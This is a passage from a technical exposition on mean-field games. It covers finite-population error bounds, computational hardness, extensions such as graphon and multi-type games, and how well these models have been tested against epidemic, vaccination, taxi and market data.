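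3. A small change in the population changes rewards only a little. At every date, the deviator therefore expects almost the same reward as it would get if the distribution were exactly $\mu_n$. If rewards change at most in proportion to the distribution, the error is of order $1/\sqrt N$. This is true of every policy, including $\pi$.
4. Against exactly $\mu_n$, no policy beats $\pi$. In the finite game, a deviator can therefore gain at most twice the error from step 3, added up over all dates.

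In Guo and Laurière's theorem, a deviator can react only to the date and its own state. Huang and Ma prove the same kind of result for the malware model, and theirs holds even if the deviator can see the state of every other machine.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a large finite game can have equilibria that are very different from any mean-field equilibrium. In a finite group, players who watch one another can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who defects. In an infinite population, a single defector does not change the distribution, so the other players cannot react to the defection.

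### How large the error is

In the malware model's equilibrium, the standard deviation of infection across machines is 0.344. (This figure and those below for the toy games, the malware model and the epidemic are calculations.) The average over 100 machines therefore has a standard deviation of 0.034 and usually lies between 0.28 and 0.41, around the predicted 0.346. With 1,000 machines, the number in Subramanian and Mahajan's experiment, the standard deviation is 0.011 and the usual range is 0.32 to 0.37.

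The gain from deviating can be much smaller than these errors suggest. In the toy infection game, an infected agent's penalty is proportional to the share infected, so fluctuations in that share cancel out on average, but the agent itself still counts toward it. When it is infected, it expects a share of $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2N}$ to be infected instead of ½, which makes protecting itself slightly better than not doing so. An agent that always protects itself when infected gains $0.1/N$ over its lifetime compared with the equilibrium policy. With 100 agents, that is a gain of 0.001, compared with a lifetime loss of 0.80.

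Fluctuations matter more when rewards have a kink. Suppose people choose between walking, which has a reward of 0, and a bus that is unpleasant only when more than half of them take it, with a reward of $-\max(0,z-\tfrac12)$, where $z$ is the share on the bus. Everyone tossing a coin is a mean-field equilibrium, because exactly half then take the bus and both choices have a reward of 0. But with 100 people, a passenger loses 0.022 on average, because the share is sometimes above half and there is no offsetting benefit when it is below. Someone who always walks instead of tossing a coin gains 0.011 on average. With 1,000 people the gain falls to 0.0033, roughly as the $1/\sqrt N$ rate predicts.

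Recent work proves the faster rate for some structured markets. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) studies traders who buy and sell around a change in a stock index, and proves that a trader's gain from deviating is of order $1/N$. The result applies when all traders start with no holdings, and does not cover play after someone has departed from the equilibrium.

Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, point out that most theorems bound the gain only on average, so a few agents with unusual starting states might still gain a lot. They prove a bound that holds for every agent under strong smoothness assumptions. Under more usual assumptions, it holds for all agents whose starting state is within a range that widens as the population grows. This matters for quantities without an upper limit, such as wealth, but not when states are bounded, as in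 the malware model.

Agents don't have to randomise for the approximation to work. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) proves that they can divide themselves among deterministic policies in the right proportions, rounded to whole agents. In the toy infection game, if a quarter of the agents never protected themselves and the rest always did so when infected, the share infected would be $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12$, as in the equilibrium where every infected agent protects itself with probability $\tfrac12$.

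*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) splits a learned policy's exploitability in the $N$-agent game into its exploitability in the mean-field game and an error from the finite population. Only the finite-population error shrinks as $N$ grows, so a larger population does not remove the error from learning the policy approximately. The bound on the finite-population error contains the square of the number of dates.

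### When small errors grow

Step 1 of the proof fails if the population affects transitions, because agents' states are then no longer independent. A chance excess of infected people today causes more infections tomorrow. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, work out how much this matters. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one date's transitions can magnify the gap between two populations that follow the same policy. For a game with $H$ dates, they prove that

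$$\varepsilon_N\le C\,\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\,\big(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1}\big).$$

If the population does not affect transitions, $L$ is at most 1 and the bound grows no faster than $H^3$. If $L$ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the game.

In the epidemic model of Magnino and colleagues, with the values used earlier, an extra infection at the start of an outbreak becomes 1.4 infections after one date if everyone keeps full contact. Near the equilibrium with 10.6% infected, susceptible people average only 22% of full contact, and errors shrink by only 1.2% per date, so chance fluctuations build up. With 1,000 people, the infected share has a standard deviation of about 0.029, three times what it would be if infections were independent. With 100 people, the same calculation gives 0.092, almost as large as the equilibrium share.

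In any finite population, this disease eventually dies out by chance and cannot return. After that, people who keep to the equilibrium policy still average 22% of full contact, although full contact has become safe. Anyone who notices can gain 0.78 per date.

Yardim and colleagues also show that exponential growth is unavoidable in some games. Their example has six states and two actions, and half the agents start on the left and half on the right. In each round of two dates, the split between the sides determines where agents go next, and a small imbalance grows about fivefold. An exactly even split stays even, and the only equilibrium is then to choose between the actions at random. But a finite population almost never divides exactly evenly. A typical imbalance becomes large after about $\log_5\sqrt N$ rounds, or between one and two rounds for 100 agents, four for a million and seven for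 eight billion. All agents soon end up on the same side, and those who keep randomising lose a fixed amount per date. To prevent this, $N$ must grow at least in proportion to $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of dates, so a game with 30 dates may need on the order of a billion agents.

The finite game is not especially difficult. Yardim and colleagues note that it has a simple policy, the same at every date, and that a player gains little per date by deviating from it when the game is long. The mean-field solution is a different policy because it relies on a forecast of perfect balance.

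For stationary equilibria, Yardim and colleagues prove that exploitability is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$ if transitions never magnify differences between populations. Without this condition, exploitability in some games falls no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the exponent is 0.15, so halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents, versus four times as many under the usual $1/\sqrt N$ rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about $6\times10^{20}$ times as many.

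These are worst cases, from games that are very sensitive to the population. The malware model, the toy market and the beach games avoid the problem because the population affects only their rewards. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) finds a similar condition for agents who act in batches instead of all at once, proving a $1/\sqrt N$ guarantee if the population's influence on transitions is weak enough. If idle agents' transitions don't depend on the population, the guarantee holds for any batch size, but if active agents' transitions depend on it too strongly, the bound fails for every batch size.

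### Why finding an equilibrium can be hard

The theorem assumes that we already have the mean-field equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding it is PPAD-complete if all we know is that rewards and transitions change at most in proportion to changes in the population.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds it quickly in every case. The problem that defines the class is to find an end of a path in an enormous network of one-way paths, given the start of one path and a way to look up the neighbours of any point. An end exists because every path must stop somewhere, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. A PPAD-complete problem, such as finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game, is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore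 give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Yardim and colleagues prove three such results:

- **Stationary games.** Even if the policy is given and only the distribution it induces is missing, finding that distribution is PPAD-complete when the population affects transitions. The proof builds a game that works like an electronic circuit. Each state stands for a component, the share of agents in it represents a signal, and the transitions add and compare signals.
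- **Games with two dates.** These are PPAD-complete even if the population does not affect transitions.
- **Games with two dates and linear rewards.** These are PPAD-complete too, but only if the required accuracy is part of the problem. A method that is fast for moderate accuracy remains possible.

The proof for linear rewards turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the population plays as player 1 and half as player 2. At the first date, each agent picks a strategy by moving to the state that represents it. At the second date, it earns that strategy's average payoff against the strategies in the other half. An equilibrium of the mean-field game is also an equilibrium of the two-player game.

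The same construction shows why the result does not cover monotone games. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two players' payoff tables, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences between two populations in the shares choosing each strategy. The Lasry–Lions sum is $d_1^\top(A+B)\,d_2$. If the payoffs always have the same total, this sum is zero and the weak condition holds, but these are zero-sum games, which linear programming solves quickly. In other two-player games, the sum can generally be positive, so the hard cases are not monotone.

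*Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) gives an algorithm for monotone games that searches over the share of agents in each combination of date, state and action. Simple gradient steps can circle the equilibrium forever, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the algorithm also pulls each step slightly back towards the starting point, then moves to the nearest shares that the transitions allow. Its error provably falls like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, without softmax policies and even if there are several equilibria. The rewards must satisfy the weak Lasry–Lions condition, and the transitions must not depend on the population.

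Games in which agents respond to a single number can also be easy to solve, even if they are not monotone. Light's halving search finds that number to one part in a million with about 20 forecasts, and testing each forecast requires only solving a single-agent problem and a linear calculation of the long-run distribution. This search doesn't work for the two-player construction because agents there have to know the share of the population that chose each strategy, and the number of shares grows with the size of the game.

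PPAD-completeness is also a property of families of games whose size can grow without limit, so it does not imply that a particular game with seven states is hard, or that a typical large game is. In the benchmark of Magnino and colleagues, repeated best response solved many random games with 25 states almost exactly.

### A few dominant firms

The law of large numbers needs many agents of similar weight. If 100 firms compete and one has 30% of the market while the others share the rest equally, the market average fluctuates about as much as it would with 10 equal firms. The large firm also knows that its own choices move the average. For these reasons, Adlakha and colleagues require a light tail.

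If a market has a dominant firm, one solution is to model it separately. The small firms still form a mean field, but their policies also respond to the large firm's state, and the large firm takes into account how they will react. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies games with $N$ followers and a leader who moves first. It proves that the followers' mean-field policies are still an approximate equilibrium, although the error in general shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$.

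### Shocks that hit everyone

Adding agents does not average out a shock that they all share. If the infection levels of any two machines in the malware model had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they run the same software, the average infection would have a standard deviation of 0.114 with 100 machines and 0.109 with 1,000. No number of machines would bring it below 0.109. The approximation theorem of Adlakha and colleagues explicitly excludes such shocks.

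Agents usually can't plan for every possible sequence of shocks, because the number of sequences grows too quickly. Tracking a few totals instead can give poor forecasts. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (Islah and Light, 2025) proposes limiting how far ahead agents look. An agent correctly forecasts prices or total output for every possible sequence of shocks over the next few dates, and assumes they stay constant after that. With two possible shocks per date, looking one date ahead takes 2 forecasts, and looking five ahead takes 62. At the next date, the agent looks ahead again and may change its plan.

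Islah and Light prove that such an equilibrium exists under mild conditions and compute it for an economy with booms and recessions and for firms that compete on capacity. Prices and output vary more when agents look further ahead, because their responses to the changes they foresee create further changes. Forecast errors therefore grow at first as foresight increases, but they must eventually fall as it becomes unlimited. Because of these errors, the equilibrium differs from the one in the standard theorem, and an agent who could see further than the others might gain by deviating, even in an infinite population.

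### Agents of several types

When a population has several types of agents, such as commuters and bus operators, each type can have its own policy and distribution. Jeloka and colleagues define an equilibrium of such a game as one in which each type's policy is a best response to the distributions of all types. The smallest group can limit the accuracy of the infinite-population answer. With 25 bus operators, the share of them in a given state can have a standard deviation of up to 0.1, however many commuters there are.

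If every agent is slightly different, sorting them into types is itself an approximation. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) groups similar players and bounds the exploitability that the grouping adds. The bound grows with the differences within each group, especially in groups that strongly influence other players. Smaller groups have smaller differences but larger sampling errors, so dividing the population more finely eventually stops helping.

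### Agents who meet only their neighbours

In a mean-field game, everyone responds to the same population, but people catch diseases from their contacts and firms compete mainly with similar firms. Graphon games, such as Cui and Koeppl's investment game, include such networks. If agents have labels between 0 and 1 and the graphon $W(u,v)$ gives the strength of the connection between agents $u$ and $v$, the common average $z$ becomes a separate one for each label,

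$$z_u=\int_0^1 W(u,v)\sum_x x\,\mu_v(x)\,dv,$$

where $\mu_v$ is the distribution of states for agents with label $v$. If $W$ is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary average. Zhou and colleagues show that the equilibrium of a graphon game gives an approximate equilibrium for a finite game on a dense network, where each agent is connected to a substantial fraction of all the others.

*Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (Amini, Cao and colleagues, 2026) models agents who respond to their neighbours' states and actions, as traders selling large holdings do. The paper's finite-population guarantee covers all but a small share of the players.

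Dense networks describe most human contact poorly. Someone with 150 contacts in a city of a million is affected by the average of only those 150 people. If people varied as much as in the malware model, the standard deviation of that average would be 0.028, and doubling the city's population would not change it.

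## How well do these models match real epidemics and markets?

Most results so far come from simulated agents that behave exactly as the theory assumes. Few researchers have compared mean-field games with what real people or firms did, and those few have usually used the data to set a model's inputs, not to test its predictions.

### Influenza in France, 2009–2010

French health authorities wanted to vaccinate 70–75% of the population against the 2009 H1N1 influenza but reached about 8%, at a cost of around €500 million. Other countries also fell short. Italy, for example, aimed for 40% and reached at most 4%. Laguzet and Turinici (2015), in *Individual vaccination as Nash equilibrium in a SIR model*, studied the French case with a game in which people weigh the drawbacks of the vaccine, including its side effects, against the harm from influenza.

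Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the first cost to the second, and let $p$ be the probability that a susceptible person who never seeks the vaccine will still fall ill. Vaccination is worthwhile as long as $p\ge\rho$. Since $p$ falls as the epidemic runs its course, people in equilibrium seek the vaccine early and then stop. From then on, $p$ solves

$$1-p=e^{-(\beta/\nu)(\mu_I+p\,\mu_S)},$$

where $\mu_I+p\mu_S$ is the share of the population that is infected now or will be later. Vaccination therefore ends when $\mu_S$ and $\mu_I$ satisfy this equation with $p=\rho$. With $\beta/\nu=1.35$, $\rho=0.1$ and 1% of people infected, for example, they stop when 68% are still susceptible (a calculation from the formula). A planner would continue for longer.

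To apply the model, Laguzet and Turinici estimated weekly infections using data from a network of French doctors, doubling the figures because only about half of infected people see a doctor. They took $\beta/\nu=1.35$ from the range in earlier research and adjusted the recovery rate and the starting shares to match the epidemic's peak and total size. The match was good, but they used the observed vaccination curve as an input instead of letting the equilibrium predict it, so the match supports the epidemic equations but not the theory of behaviour.

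The theory of behaviour is used only in the last step. Vaccinations peaked in weeks 50–51 of 2009 and then fell sharply, while a susceptible person still had a 5–10% chance of catching the disease. If people stopped for the reason in the model, they considered the vaccine 5–10% as bad as influenza, which Laguzet and Turinici call a huge value. Others were still seeking the vaccine in week 10 of 2010, when the remaining risk was below 1%. Laguzet and Turinici infer that there were at least two groups, one of them very worried about the vaccine.

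This inference assumes the theory and does not test it. If each group can have its own $\rho$, the model can reproduce any gradual decline in vaccination. The estimate also assumes individuals treat the vaccine as fully effective, although it worked only 71.9% of the time. Someone who knew this would have stopped at the same moment with a $\rho$ of 3.6–7.2% (again a calculation). Access may have mattered too, because people officially needed a posted invitation. Laguzet and Turinici answer that many centres were underused by mid-December and issued almost 2.7 million invitations on the spot.

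Independent evidence from a French survey supports the idea that people had a low opinion of the vaccine. Of the respondents, 66.5% worried about vaccine safety and only 37.1% considered the illness severe. The survey also linked vaccination to past vaccination against seasonal influenza and to advice from health professionals, neither of which is in the game. A stricter test would be to estimate $\rho$ from one season and use it to predict the next.

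### COVID-19, and people in a laboratory

COVID-19 produced far more data, but most mean-field games of the pandemic still don't try to reproduce it. Liu and Dayanıklı, for example, use survey-based simulations to check their theorems. The review *Recent Advances in Modeling and Control of Epidemics* (2022) covers several games in which researchers computed the equilibrium and compared it with the social optimum. It also mentions a data-driven model that captures the trends in reported COVID-19 data, but this is a weak test of how the model represents behaviour, because cases rise and fall in almost any epidemic model.

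Verma, Kumar and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *An evolutionary game theory approach to modeling behavioural interaction in disclosing infection*, come closer. They model whether people voluntarily disclose that they may be infected, and estimate behavioural parameters and transmission rates together by fitting hospitalised cases in Chile. They use an evolutionary game, in which choices with better results generally spread through the population, whereas agents in a mean-field game respond to a forecast. They conclude that authorities can encourage disclosure by giving accurate information about the disease's severity and hospital capacity.

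A single series of case numbers is weak evidence for this, because behaviour and biology affect it in similar ways. In Liu and Dayanıklı's equations, for example, contact and the transmission rate appear only as a product, so a constant rate of 0.4 with half of normal contact gives the same epidemic as a rate of 0.2 with normal contact. The two can be separated only if contact changes over time and nothing else that affects transmission changes at the same moment.

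In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the costs of vaccination and illness, so researchers don't have to guess how people perceive them. In a 2012 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and colleagues, "young" players contributed more to stopping the spread of influenza and "elderly" players were at greater risk from it. When players earned money for their own points, more elderly than young players paid for the vaccine, as in the selfish equilibrium. When they earned money for the group's points, more young than elderly players did, as a planner would want.

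Yoko Ibuka and colleagues measured free-riding directly in a 2014 experiment. Participants were less likely to accept a vaccine if more of their group had accepted it in the previous round, as the theory predicts. But they were more likely to accept it after catching the disease, so they relied on recent experience and not only on a forecast.

### Estimating a market

Industrial economists have much more practice in fitting games to data. Early empirical work was slow because researchers had to solve the game again for every guess at its parameters. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, the current methods avoid this by working from the choices that firms actually made:

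1. Estimate from the data how often firms in each situation take each action, and how their situations then change.
2. Treat these estimates as each firm's forecast of its rivals, and calculate what every action would be worth for a given set of profits and costs.
3. Adjust the profits and costs until the actions that firms chose most often are the most valuable ones.

Researchers can therefore estimate games that are much too complex to solve. Predicting the effect of a new policy is harder, because rivals will behave differently under it and researchers have to compute the new equilibrium. Oblivious equilibrium is useful for this step. Daniel Xu, for example, used it to estimate a model of research spending, investment, entry and exit among Korean makers of electric motors in the 1990s.

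Many of the industries that economists have studied are poor candidates for the mean-field approximation. The applications that Aguirregabiria and colleagues review include the rivalry between Intel and AMD in microprocessors, competition between airlines, and hospital markets. Two firms are too few to average over, so the fact that traditional methods fit these markets is not evidence for the mean-field approximation.

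Even with a suitable industry and perfect data, behaviour may not determine the parameters. Aguirregabiria and colleagues list the discount factor as hard to identify, and the toy market with two quality levels shows why. In its equilibrium, 58% of firms have high quality and 27.5% of the others invest at each date. An investment cost of 1.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 produces exactly this behaviour, but so does a cost of 2.07 with a discount factor of 0.95. If the cost then falls by 0.1, the share of high-quality firms rises by 11 percentage points in the first case and by 8 in the second, so an economist who assumed the wrong discount factor would mispredict the size of the rise.

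Taxis are a better match for the theory, since a city has thousands of drivers and each has little effect individually. Ata, Barjesteh and Kumar fitted a mean-field model to records of New York's yellow taxis in 2019. In their model, a driver's revenue depends on the pickup area, the passenger's destination and the number of empty taxis nearby, and fares vary by area. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* builds on this model with a month of trips in part of Queens, divided into a 10-by-10 grid. It assumes two kinds of drivers with different preferences and infers a reward for each.

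The resulting pricing and driving policy raises average profit by 2.3–3.4%, or 11 to 16 cents per ride, while 0.4–0.7% fewer passengers get a taxi. These profits are computed from real passenger demand, but nobody charged these fares. All the reported gains assume a price ceiling between 5 and 20 times the standard fare, while passengers in the fitted model would accept at most 2.33 times the standard fare.

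### Working back from behaviour to rewards

The taxi study uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) points out that economists have done this for decades under names such as model estimation. In a mean-field game, the observed policy $\pi^E$ and distribution $\mu^E$ must form an equilibrium under that reward.

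Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, write this as

$$\max_r\Big[J_r(\pi^E;\mu^E)-\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi;\mu^E)\Big],$$

where $J_r$ is the lifetime reward under a candidate $r$. The bracket is the exploitability of the observed policy with its sign reversed. Its maximum is therefore zero, and a reward reaches it when no single agent could have done better. The computer estimates $\mu^E$ by counting how many observed agents are in each state, so it doesn't have to solve for a new equilibrium each time it adjusts $r$.

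An earlier, population-level method treats the population as one decision-maker. It replaces the second term with $\max_\pi J_r(\pi;M(\pi))$, so it looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is the planner's optimum. Chen and colleagues show that this is valid only if agents cooperate. If they are selfish, the method attributes their free-riding to some other cause.

We can calculate how large the error can be in the toy infection game. Suppose we observe its equilibrium, where half the population is infected and half of infected people protect themselves, and we know every part of the reward except the protection cost $\lambda$. An individual-level analysis uses the fact that infected people are indifferent between protecting themselves and not, which gives $\lambda=\tfrac23(0.1+0.5)=0.4$, the true cost. A population-level analysis gives 2.2, the cost at which a planner would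 accept this much infection.

The mistake also affects predictions. If a cheaper test cut the cost of protection by 0.2, every infected person would protect themselves and the infected share would fall from 50% to 33%. The population-level reward predicts a fall to only 45%.

Chen and colleagues also write that a unique equilibrium is always the cooperative optimum. The same toy game is a counterexample, because it has only one equilibrium, but everyone would be better off under the planner's policy.

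Too many rewards satisfy the individual-level formula. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, remove this solution by assuming that agents receive an entropy bonus and so follow softmax policies. With a reward of zero, such agents would act completely at random, and observed behaviour is normally not random. The assumption also lets the method learn from people who usually choose good actions but not always the best ones. The algorithm trains two networks against each other, one to generate behaviour and one to distinguish it from the observed behaviour. The second network's scores provide the estimated reward.

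Even so, some ambiguity about the reward remains. For any function $g$ of the agent's state and the population, adding $\gamma g(x',\mu')-g(x,\mu)$ to the reward for moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the lifetime total only by $-g(x_0,\mu_0)$, which no policy can affect. A method that treats such a term as part of the reward for the action fits the original behaviour perfectly, but it can fail when the transition rules change, as they would after a better vaccine is introduced.

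### Malware and investment, with simulated behaviour

Both papers test their methods on the ten-level malware game and the investment game with quality from 0 to 9. All the "observed" behaviour is simulated. A program computes the equilibrium from a known reward, then generates the trajectories that the method learns from. The table shows the statistical distance, after the transition rules change, between behaviour under the recovered reward and the correct behaviour. The distance is summed over all states and dates, and zero is a perfect match.

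| Test | Adversarial method | Individual-level method | Population-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper, investment | – | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| 2022 paper, malware | – | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| 2021 paper, investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| 2021 paper, malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 |

The population-level method does worst in all four tests, as the theory predicts for selfish agents. The other two are harder to rank. In the 2021 paper, the adversarial method comes closest to the correct policy, but the individual-level method comes closer to the correct lifetime reward in both games. In the investment game, the correct lifetime reward is −35.87, and the individual-level method gives −35.92 while the adversarial method gives −35.19.

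In the 2022 paper's investment test, the reward term $-cz$ does not affect how selfish firms behave, so their behaviour contains no information about $c$. Yet the paper scores each recovered reward by its cooperative optimum, which depends heavily on $c$. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the method identified what motivates firms.

Some of the figures may also be mislabelled. For agents with only a slight tendency to randomise, the 2021 paper gives distances of 0.31, 0.41, 1.54, 7.09 and 0.68 for the adversarial method in the five games. The 2022 paper gives the same five distances, to two decimals, for the individual-level method in a different experiment. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

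The method in the taxi study also works on simulated populations whose agents have different, unlabelled rewards. It infers each agent's type from its trajectory, and it came closer to the correct behaviour than the two methods that assume all agents are alike. Assuming a mixed population is more realistic for real data, since the French vaccination data also appear to contain at least two groups.

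### What a policymaker could rely on

Some of the models' predictions about the direction of an effect are reasonably safe. People have less reason to protect themselves when others do, and the laboratory evidence agrees with the theory on this. Cheaper investment should raise average quality where better rivals reduce the profit from improving. But these predictions are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. In the earlier epidemic game, for example, the harm from masks depends on the assumption that each unit of contact is worth as much as the last, which no study described here has measured.

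The magnitudes these models compute are not yet reliable. The best subsidy, the fall in infections after a rule change and the rise in quality after a tax cut all depend on costs and discount factors that researchers may not be able to estimate from behaviour alone. A policymaker could use the computed magnitudes to compare scenarios, preferably over a range of parameters, but not as forecasts.

For some quantities, the models cannot reliably predict either the size or the direction of a change. Uptake in a new vaccination campaign, for example, depends on perceptions that the French study could infer only afterwards. In a market with several equilibria, a subsidy might do nothing or move the whole market to a different equilibrium. A welfare estimate that includes a population effect like $-cz$ also needs separate evidence, such as surveys or direct measurements of the damage.
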